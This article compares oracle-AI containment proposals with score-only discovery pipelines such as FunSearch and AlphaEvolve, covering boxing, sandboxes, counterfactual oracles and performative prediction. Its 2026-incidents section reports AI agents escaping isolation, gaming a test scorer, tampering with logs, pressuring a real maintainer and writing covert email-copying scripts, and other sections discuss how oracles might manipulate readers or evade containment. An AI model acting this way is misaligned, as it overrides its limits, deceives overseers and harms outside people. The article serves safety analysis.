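# Oracle AI Proposals as Precedents for Score-Only Discovery Pipelines

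## Oracle AI and score-only discovery pipelines

An Oracle AI is an AI designed to affect the world only by answering questions. It has no robot body, bank account or internet connection. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. Writers on AI safety discussed the design from about 2000 to 2020, mostly for machines far more intelligent than humans, because it seemed to keep much of the benefit of such a machine while removing most of its power to act.

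The oracle AI proposals described a machine that only answers questions, and no such machine existed at the time. Since 2023, Google DeepMind and other groups have published systems with a similar outline. In a score-only discovery pipeline, a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the score determines which programs are kept. The best-known examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, which have produced new results in mathematics and computer science. No person reads most of what the model writes. The oracle proposals explained in some detail how a machine that only answers questions might still do harm, and people can now test those arguments against real systems.

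### Where the oracle idea came from

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate, credit the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main early treatment is *Thinking inside the box: using and controlling an Oracle AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. They sketched an architecture for an oracle and reviewed ways to measure its accuracy. They also discussed boxing (confining the system physically and informationally so that only its permitted output leaves), which questions would be safe to ask, and how the oracle might exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act, but still potentially dangerous. Later writers refined the design, for instance by proposing a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

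Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, had already criticized the hope that an oracle would need no goals because it would "just answer questions" in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that very few of the replies a machine could give are right, so a machine that reliably gives right ones must steer toward a narrow target. To do that, it must plan which knowledge to acquire, how to distil what it observes, and how to improve its own code. The LessWrong contributors add that a process whose goal is to have correct beliefs would do better with more computing power. An oracle might therefore conclude that the best way to answer a hard question is to turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, even though people live there.

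The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. If a machine is reliably right, then almost by definition some process in it picks right answers out of many wrong ones. It does not follow that this process forms plans about the world outside the box, which would require the machine to represent that world and weigh actions in it. Bostrom's own example of a narrow superintelligent oracle, the pocket calculator, does neither.

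Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with three other designs, or "castes", in a chapter that Katja Grace summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly toward distant objectives. A tool, as contributors to the EA Forum define it, is more like an instrument than an agent, and its advocates claim this makes it less risky. The categories overlap, since an oracle could be a tool without any agency or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

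Bostrom thought it less obvious than it looks that the oracle is the safest of these castes. A strong system of any caste could more or less emulate the others, so the castes differ in how people try to control them and hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. He also worried about dependence on a single human. But he did see a reason to prefer an oracle to a genie. Operators who mean to confine a system tightly may do better to give it less access to the world from the start and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. Discovery pipelines produce blueprints in this sense, since they output a program or a mathematical construction that somebody else may then use.

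Grace suggested that two separate scales lie behind the castes, goal-directedness and human oversight. People usually imagine a tool as having little goal-directedness and a lot of oversight, but she pointed out that a system could have little of both. Such an "autonomous tool" would run on its own without pursuing any particular outcome. A discovery pipeline fits that description better than it fits any of Bostrom's four castes. It can work through thousands of candidates without a person stepping in, and its design doesn't require any component to have goals.

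### A discovery loop, step by step

The working of a pipeline is easiest to follow on a small problem. Take 26 circles and a square with sides of length 1. The task is to place the circles inside the square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles may differ in size. Written out, one has to choose centres (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radii rᵢ, for i from 1 to 26, that maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆, subject to two conditions:

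- every circle lies inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ;
- no two circles overlap: the distance between centres i and j is at least rᵢ + rⱼ.

A simple arrangement places twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, for a sum of radii of 2.5. A 26th circle in the gap between four neighbours has radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), about 0.041, which brings the total to about 2.541. The areas of the circles cannot add up to more than 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a crude upper bound of √(26/π), about 2.877, on the sum of radii. The best known sum was 2.6340 until *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.6358, often truncated to 2.635, an improvement of less than 0.1 per cent.

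The search doesn't require knowing the true maximum. A computer checks an arrangement by making 104 comparisons with the walls of the square and 325 between pairs of circles, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. Pipelines of this type depend on problems like this one, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

Before the loop begins, people write the evaluation function and a first program, which may be as naive as the grid above, and mark the part of the code that the system may change.

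1. *Pick a parent.* A controller, which is an ordinary piece of software, draws a program from the program database, the store of candidates that already have scores. It draws a few others as inspiration. High scorers have better odds, but the draw leaves room for weaker programs that do something different.
2. *Prompt the generator.* The controller pastes these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model, the generator, for an improvement. The reply is a candidate. For the circles it might replace the square grid with staggered rows, or add a routine that nudges the centres and lets the radii grow.
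3. *Run the candidate.* The evaluator executes the new program within fixed limits. Here the program should return 78 numbers, namely 52 coordinates and 26 radii.
4. *Score it.* The evaluator checks the walls and the overlaps and adds up the radii. An arrangement that breaks a rule is invalid, however large its sum.
5. *Store or discard it.* Valid candidates go into the database with their scores, and the system throws the failures away.
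6. *Repeat*, with a database that now holds slightly different programs to draw on.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, mostly using a variant they call search mode. Each candidate in this mode is a program that searches for a good construction instead of printing one directly. It starts from the best construction found so far and tries to improve it within a time budget of, say, 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best construction it finds. Candidates work this way because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, whereas a search program, once written, can try millions of constructions by itself. The loop carries both the programs and the best construction from round to round.

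### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which used Codey, a Google model for writing code, as its generator. Codey's weights did not change during the search, so all the improvement took place in the database of programs. Each prompt contained two earlier programs, sorted by score and labelled as versions 0 and 1, and ended with the header of a version 2 for the model to complete. To keep the population varied, FunSearch divided it into "islands" that evolved separately. It periodically cleared the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

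The cap set problem asks for the largest collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three add up to zero modulo 3. People wrote a program skeleton that adds vectors one at a time and skips any that would break this rule. The generator wrote only the function that ranks the vectors, so a bad ranking could make the cap set small but not invalid. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known. It took on the order of a million samples from the model, typically with 15 samplers and 150 evaluators running in parallel.

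AlphaEvolve keeps the same loop but gives the generator much richer context and more code to edit. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The generator combines two Gemini models, a fast one that proposes many candidates and a stronger one that occasionally proposes better ones. It usually returns its proposal as a set of edits, each giving a passage in the parent program and its replacement. The evaluation function can return several scores, and users can arrange tests in stages of rising difficulty so that weak candidates drop out early. Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent and beat it in about 20 per cent. Its most publicised result was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best previous method of this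 general type, from 1969, needed 49.

The design is not limited to one company. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine benchmarks, although the comparison uses the figures Novikov and colleagues published, not a fresh run of their system. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to software that computes with encrypted data. FunSearch's database keeps any program that runs correctly, but this paper describes a stricter rule, in which only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database.

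### Three routes out of the generator

In score-only discovery pipelines, the generator's output has effects through three routes, each with a different recipient, though people often describe these systems as if the output were only scored.

On the evaluation route, a program runs the candidate and returns a number or a short list of numbers. Normally no person or language model reads the candidate there. Strictly, "score-only" describes only this route. But even here, AlphaEvolve's users can add a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, which are hard to capture in an evaluation function. Because candidates are code that executes on somebody's machine, operators run them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for untrusted code.

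Along the prompt route, programs that scored well go back to the generator whole, including their variable names and comments, as material for later rounds. Novikov and colleagues print the edits that led to their matrix result. In one of them, the model shrank the random starting values and added a comment explaining that this should encourage low-rank solutions, which were the goal of the search. The comment has no effect when the program runs, so the evaluator doesn't detect it, but a later call to the model has it in the prompt. The score therefore determines which programs return to the generator, but not what else they contain. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in the prompt, using suggestions from the model itself.

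Novikov and colleagues removed the prompt route in an experiment by giving the model the same initial program every time instead of programs from the database. With three runs per setting, results fell well short of the full system's on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. One could remove this route for safety, but the system would lose much of its strength.

When the output goes to people, the winning program leaves the pipeline. FunSearch lets its user retrieve the top programs at any moment, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues read them. One ranking function had raised a known lower bound in the cap set problem from 2.2180 to 2.2184. They noticed that its code treated the coordinates in four symmetrical groups of three, and they used that hint to raise the bound further. In search mode the winning programs are hard to interpret, so people study the constructions instead,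 and one of these inspired a paper by the mathematician Terence Tao. Other winning programs are deployed directly. Google installed a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, a few lines long, across its entire fleet of data centres.

The human route carries little output compared with the others. Reading a million FunSearch samples at one a minute, without sleep, would take a person almost two years. People see only the samples that remain after selection by score.

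### Matching the parts

A pipeline can be compared to an oracle in two ways. To the user, the whole pipeline is the oracle, which takes a problem and later returns its best answer. Inside the pipeline, the generator corresponds to the oracle and the evaluator to the person who receives the answers. The table below follows the inner view because there a machine receives the generator's output, whereas the oracle proposals assume a human reader.

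| Part of the oracle design | Its role there | Counterpart in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What people ask | Problem statement, initial program and evaluation function |
| Box | Keeps in everything except the permitted output | Sandbox for running candidates, with limits on time and memory |
| Reward | What the designers have the oracle maximise | The score, which decides which candidates stay in the program database |
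| Answer channel | The form in which a reply leaves | The text of the candidate and whatever it outputs when run |
| Checking | How people verify a reply | The evaluator, and sometimes an expert's inspection of the winner |
| Use of the answers | People read the reply and act on it | Later prompts, published results, installed software |
| Affordances | What the system can see, edit, run and reach | Context in the prompt, editable code, computing time and hardware |

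### What each risk needs

Writers on oracle AI predicted many harms, which are easier to analyze if we identify the conditions each one requires.

Some harms require a generator with goals of its own. For example, an oracle would convert the outside world into computing hardware only if it preferred some states of the world over others and chose its behaviour accordingly.

Selection by score is enough to cause other harms. Suppose the evaluator for the circles accepts very small overlaps to allow for rounding errors. A candidate whose circles overlap by the full allowance can then score slightly higher than one whose circles don't overlap. Over many rounds, the database fills with arrangements that overlap by exactly as much as the evaluator permits. No component has to intend this, and it would happen even if the generator changed the code at random, provided the search ran long enough.

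Bostrom noted that somebody might misuse an oracle that works exactly as its designers intended. In a discovery pipeline, people can cause harm through the score they write as well as through how they use the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how scientists work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system toward valid solutions. If an expert stops too early, the pipeline optimises the wrong thing.

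Two substitutions help identify where a given risk comes from. The first replaces the language model with an operator that mutates code by fixed rules, of the kind programmers used in evolutionary searches for decades before language models could write code. If the harm would still occur, it does not depend on a generator with goals. The second supposes that a human engineer wrote the winning program and handed it over with the same score. If the harm would still occur in that case too, it comes from the people who wrote the score or used the result.

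Bostrom's own view of tools somewhat complicates this sorting. A participant in the reading group's next session, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, took his argument to be that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. If so, a tool that searches hard would behave like an agent in the ways that matter. Another comment in the discussion offers the opposing intuition that someone who runs a general-purpose constraint solver can be fairly sure no agent will emerge during the search. A pipeline resembles the solver in that its selection happens in a loop of ordinary code, outside the generator, where anyone with access can inspect it. But the generator is a large trained model, and freezing its weights stops it from learning during the search without removing any dispositions it acquired in training.

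A single observed failure may not show which of the conditions produced it. If a language model's candidate exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the model may have produced it by accident and selection may then have favoured it, or the model may have recognised the flaw and targeted it. Among fresh candidates, before any selection, accidental exploits should be rare and become common only over successive rounds, whereas a model that targets the flaw should produce exploits at a high rate from the first prompt.

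## Boxing the system and running its answers in a sandbox

### What the box was for

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described boxing an oracle by physically isolating it. The machine is kept in a secure place without a network connection. It has no robot arms or other equipment for acting on things directly, and it communicates only through the channel that carries its answers. They also considered keeping the system in a virtual world so that it would learn about nothing else. They distrusted this idea because a very intelligent system might work out that its world was artificial, and the design of that world could give it clues about the people who built it.

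Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated the box as a problem in computer security. They expected that an artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person at most mental work, might falsify its own tests, take over other computers or hide dormant copies of itself in hardware, because these steps would help with almost any goal. They wanted containment as a tool for testing while researchers developed systems that would be safe without it, and they didn't think it could solve the problem in the long run.

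Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens the researchers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds a modest burden, for instance by preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence, and might allow the system only a few yes-or-no answers. They doubted that light containment would hold a very capable machine, because every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough, since it could still tamper with its tests, the systems that monitor it and its own hardware. They recommended several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the others,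 and alarms that shut the system down at signs of tampering.

### The answer needs a box too

An oracle's answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but a pipeline's answer is a program that the evaluator runs immediately, so both the model and its answers have to be contained.

The model is easier to contain than the code it writes. A generator without tools receives a prompt and returns text. It can't open a file, visit a website or run code, and information from earlier calls reaches it only if the program database puts it into the prompt. The model has an effect only when other software or a person uses its text.

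However, a pipeline lacks one protection that Babcock and colleagues proposed. They wanted to hide information from the contained system, including details of its container, manuals for the software it runs on and books on psychology. They thought this was feasible because researchers control everything the system learns from. But a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of public text, which covers computer security and psychology in depth. Some systems also describe the model's situation to it. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that change its own weights. The model learns from its prompt that it is the one being edited, how an edit gets accepted, and that its session is one of eight.

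The candidate is harder to contain. Once it starts, it is an ordinary computer process that can do whatever the sandbox allows, and the sandboxes in stronger pipelines allow more. According to the comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reprint, FunSearch evolves at most 10 to 20 lines of Python and needs evaluations that finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, and its evaluations can run for hours on many accelerators, the specialised chips used in machine learning. Babcock and colleagues had warned about graphics processors, a common type of accelerator. Their driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the machine, which gives an attacker many possible weaknesses to exploit.

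### What the sandbox limits

The limits on candidate programs differ between systems. *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes programs for optimisation problems with constraints. Each program gets 60 seconds and 1,024 megabytes of memory. If it crashes, a language model tries to repair it, and after a set number of failed attempts the system records it as a failure. *EVE* (2026) describes a stricter sandbox, for a method that trains image-reading models with the help of code they write. Each program can run for up to 5 seconds and be at most 2,000 characters long. It can't use the network or start other processes, and a fixed random seed makes its results reproducible.

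Limits on time and memory mostly guard against accidents. Even a program that mutated code at random would produce endless loops, and without a time limit a candidate stuck in one would occupy an evaluator forever. The ban on network access protects everyone outside the sandbox, and matters most if a candidate is deliberately harmful. A fixed output type protects the software that handles the result. For example, the circle-packing evaluator takes 78 numbers and can reject anything else.

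Even in a sandbox that meets all of these limits, a candidate can still be free to interfere with its own score without escaping. *Recursive Self-Editing* describes precautions against this. The programs run in a separate process, without network access, and reach their tools only through a single interface. They can't read the questions or answers in the final tests. The system also reruns the final program from scratch before grading, so the program can't rely on anything left over from earlier experiments.

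These protections are specific to the particular installation, so reusing the method doesn't reproduce them. The code Google DeepMind published for FunSearch doesn't include the sandbox, so anyone who reuses it has to supply one.

### Whether containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

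Suppose somebody had written a perfect harm-checker. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people. Now take an arbitrary program T with an input I, and build a new program that does the following:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone.
2. If T stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I. The harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues add that Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the conclusion to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

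The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict that it will do harm, and letting it run otherwise. Containment in this sense is impossible because it requires a correct verdict on every program. The theorem doesn't rule out refusing every program that the operator can't verify, if she is willing to reject some harmless ones. They also assume that the program's language contains an operation that harms humans, which a box is meant to remove. The first step of their proof depends on such a box, since T is harmless only because it runs in isolation.

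They reply that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or climate change, so people could not confine it to a restricted class of programs and still get the benefit. This is a reasonable objection to boxing a superintelligence, but a pipeline that packs circles needs no sensors, and its input fits on one page.

The paper's own example also shows that particular cases can be solved even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is a machine that writes as many symbols as possible, for its size, before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 machines with five working states remained unsolved, and the record holder of that size stopped after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

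*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that must stop after a fixed number of steps. If the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can in principle run the system on all 2ᴸ of them and inspect the results. Whether the system is aligned then becomes decidable, though the check may take impossibly long. The paper stresses that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment possible to check but doesn't make a system aligned with what people want.

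They also point out that an outer loop can remove the guarantee. A single call to a language model stops after a set number of words, but an agent that keeps calling the model might never stop. A discovery pipeline has an outer loop too. *EvoMaestro* (2026) lists the conditions that end such searches, including a time budget, a maximum number of programs and a target score. A target score alone doesn't guarantee that the search will end, because the search may never reach it.

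### What a time limit leaves open

With a time limit, the evaluator doesn't need to predict whether a candidate program will stop. It runs the program, ends it when the time is up, and scores whatever it has produced. This is enough for many mathematical problems, because anyone can check the result, such as an arrangement of circles, without rerunning the program.

The difficulty comes with programs that people keep using, such as a rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre. The evaluator has run such a program only on its test inputs, and the program may behave differently on others. Checking every input is rarely possible. A rule that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

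Random testing gives a weaker assurance. A program that fails on a fraction ε of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Passing all n tests therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on fewer than about 3/n of inputs. If the program is the best of M candidates, the bound rises to ln(M/0.05)/n, or about 17/n for a million candidates, because any of them could have passed by chance. Even this figure assumes that the candidates existed before the tests, whereas a pipeline builds later candidates from those that scored well on the same tests.

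Fresh tests avoid the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used them for FunSearch's work on bin packing, the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. They evolved a packing rule on generated problems of one size, then tested it on separate benchmarks, including much larger problems. On the largest problems in one standard collection, the rule used 2.47 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 4.94 per cent for best fit, a common method. This is good evidence that the rule works on similar problems, but little evidence of how it handles unusual inputs, which random tests seldom include.

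A proof can cover every input. Georgiev and colleagues describe an example from the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for small sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and a separate Google system called Deep Think derived a proof that it works, a guarantee that does not depend on the time limit. A third system, AlphaProof, formalised the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

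### The incidents of 2026

While the pipelines were producing results, a different kind of AI system was breaking out of its box. These were agents, which could use tools, see what the tools returned and decide what to do next.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI later described their actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

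Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated a hack lasting several days through an unauthorised message board. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

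Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, whereas the Hindustan Times describes a search for the answer key. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer may be looking for a way to get a pass without solving anything, rather than for answers. In a summary published a day later under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

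Babcock and colleagues had predicted much of this in 2017, including the attacks on tests and monitoring. But their explanation assumed an AI with its own goals, which would seek resources and protect itself. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed a narrower motive, in which the agents were trying to get a result on the test they had been given. Any account of motive calls for some caution because the investigation was short. Noze also notes that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did and wrote isn't fully reliable.

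The other incidents differ in how isolated the models were to begin with. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a security manager distinguishes models that circumvented their isolation from models whose operators had mistakenly left a route to the internet open. In some of the latter cases, the operators had told the models that they were in a simulation. He also mentions three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

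Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) adds a case in which a model reached outside a simulation by pressuring a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. The timeline also lists an agent that had web access from the start, so it did not need to escape. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to make up and perform tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police site in Philadelphia.

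### From agents to pipelines

None of these systems was a score-only pipeline, so the incidents do not show that a pipeline's candidates would break out in the same way. The July agents could try something, see how it failed and try again over several days. A candidate in a pipeline gets one run of limited length, usually without a network, and the next call to the generator receives little beyond a score and perhaps an error message. To attack a sandbox it has never seen, the generator would have to write a working attack in a single program or learn about the sandbox slowly over many rounds. A pipeline loses this advantage if its generator is itself a coding agent with tools.

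The generator may still be as capable as the agents that caused the incidents, since a company can use the same model for both. In that case, the generator's lack of tools and the strength of the sandbox protect outsiders. FunSearch's sandbox mainly had to stop bad code from wasting resources. If the generator can find security flaws, the sandbox has to withstand code that a skilled attacker might have written, and the poor record of sandboxing software that Babcock and colleagues found becomes much more important.

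Pipelines also have a built-in message board, the program database. In the systems that *EvoMaestro* describes, it stores the model's reasoning alongside the code and scores. The July agents had to set up a shared channel without permission, but a pipeline depends on one. The pipeline's operators can still decide which parts of a stored program reach the next prompt.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in November shows another difference, this one less favourable to pipelines. The Hindustan Times reports that one of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was uncertain why it had written them. In a pipeline, the evaluator runs whatever program the generator proposes, without a separate decision to run it. A script like that would run within moments, and only the sandbox would stop it from sending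 anything.

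## What the system is rewarded for, and whether readers can affect it

Even a perfectly secure box needs a channel through which people get the oracle's answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the box is secure and examines what an oracle could still do through that channel. The analysis focuses on the oracle's reward, and in particular on whether readers' actions can change it.

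### When one of the answers opens the box

The model is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle receives a question and chooses one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The ordinary outputs end the episode. The output e eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward. The model doesn't specify the content of e, which could be a bribe, a threat or a helpful answer with well-chosen side effects. An oracle that maximises reward and can tell which output is e will choose e, whatever the question.

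The model assumes that the oracle has both the motive and the ability to escape, so it isn't evidence that a real system would try. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle because they reasoned that a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

The simplest remedy is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It then gains nothing from e or from answering correctly, so nobody would have a reason to trust its answer.

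### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown and adds a few occasions on which an answer earns a reward without anyone reading it.

1. People ask a question, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place. Usually it doesn't.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
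4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value is known, compares the answer with it and pays the reward.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and S scores the answer against the value that F turns out to have. I_E equals 1 if an erasure event happens and 0 otherwise.

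S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value is

−Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)²

If the answer can't affect F, the oracle can't change the variance in the first term. The second term reaches its maximum, zero, when o = 𝔼(F). Some other rules that look equally sensible don't reward the oracle most for reporting the expected value. Suppose a company will earn 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so its expected profit is 4. If the penalty is the absolute difference between answer and outcome, the average penalty is 4.8 for answering 4 but only 4 for answering 0, which is the best answer under that rule.

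Since every answer that people read earns zero, the expected reward is P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E). The random draw fixes P(E), so the oracle can only raise the second factor. When E happens, nobody reads o, so o can't affect F, and 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every possible o. The best answer is therefore 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle also no longer gains by giving the output e, which earns zero if people read it and scores badly if they don't.

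The argument fails if the oracle can influence the draw or tamper with the automatic marker. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer earns zero at best, while a read answer always earns zero. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore have an incentive to get its answers read.

The design also limits which questions are useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and gives the marker the result. The oracle learns only from erased answers, which people never see, so at one erasure per hundred questions it takes 100,000 questions to collect a thousand training examples. The same paper's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, avoids erasures by limiting the oracle to a short list of answers thought safe.

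### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 to 0. If people see it, investors and customers react, and the profit is 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It received the company's identity, predicted a profit and learned only from erasure events.

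The oracle's error went to zero on erased answers but not on answers people read. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, the fully trained oracle predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, a gap of 1.8. For the most profitable company, the gap is 7.5. These errors remain because the oracle predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

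Publishing 7.8 instead wouldn't help, because the profit would respond to that figure too:

| Published prediction | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A prediction o comes true only if o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't train an oracle on answers that people read, but one that learned to be accurate on them would settle on 10.5. That answer would be self-fulfilling, since the company earns 10.5 only because people read that it would.

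An oracle that understands its influence could solve the equation directly. A much simpler system could reach the same answer without any understanding, by predicting whatever profit it observed in the previous round. Its predictions would move down the table row by row, and their distance from 10.5 would shrink by 40 per cent each round. So a system can arrive at a self-fulfilling answer without having goals, or even representing its readers.

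### Predictions that change what they predict

The same feedback occurs in ordinary statistics. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

D(θ) denotes the data that result when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data its use produces, so that retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is judged on the data its own use produces. The answer 10.5 is both, but in general a model can be one without being the other.

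Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is +1. Without the prediction's influence, the coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time. Repeated retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, at which point the model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time.

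The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. It predicts 83 per cent for a coin that lands heads about 77 per cent of the time. This model is wrong, but its average squared loss is lower (about 0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Retraining alone stops once a prediction is self-fulfilling. Making the world more predictable also requires comparing models by the results of using them. A planner that accounts for its own influence could do that, but so could a loop that tries many models on the real coin and keeps the one with the best score.

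Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. In the company example, the response is 0.6 for every unit of predicted profit. If it were 1.2, the predictions would grow without limit as the model was retrained. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability for a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from incoming data, so the result isn't limited to one way of retraining.

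A stable model can still perform badly, however. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge to the one with the highest loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, treats finding a stable point as the first goal in managing such predictions, which means letting the feedback run until it settles. A counterfactual oracle breaks the feedback instead, but its answers describe a world in which nobody reads them.

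### The incentive as a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to find such feedback using diagrams. A causal influence diagram has separate kinds of node for decisions, rewards and everything else, with arrows showing causal influence. For a system that makes a single decision, the method first removes the arrows for information that is useless to the system. The system can have an incentive to control something if a path of the remaining arrows leads from that thing to the reward.

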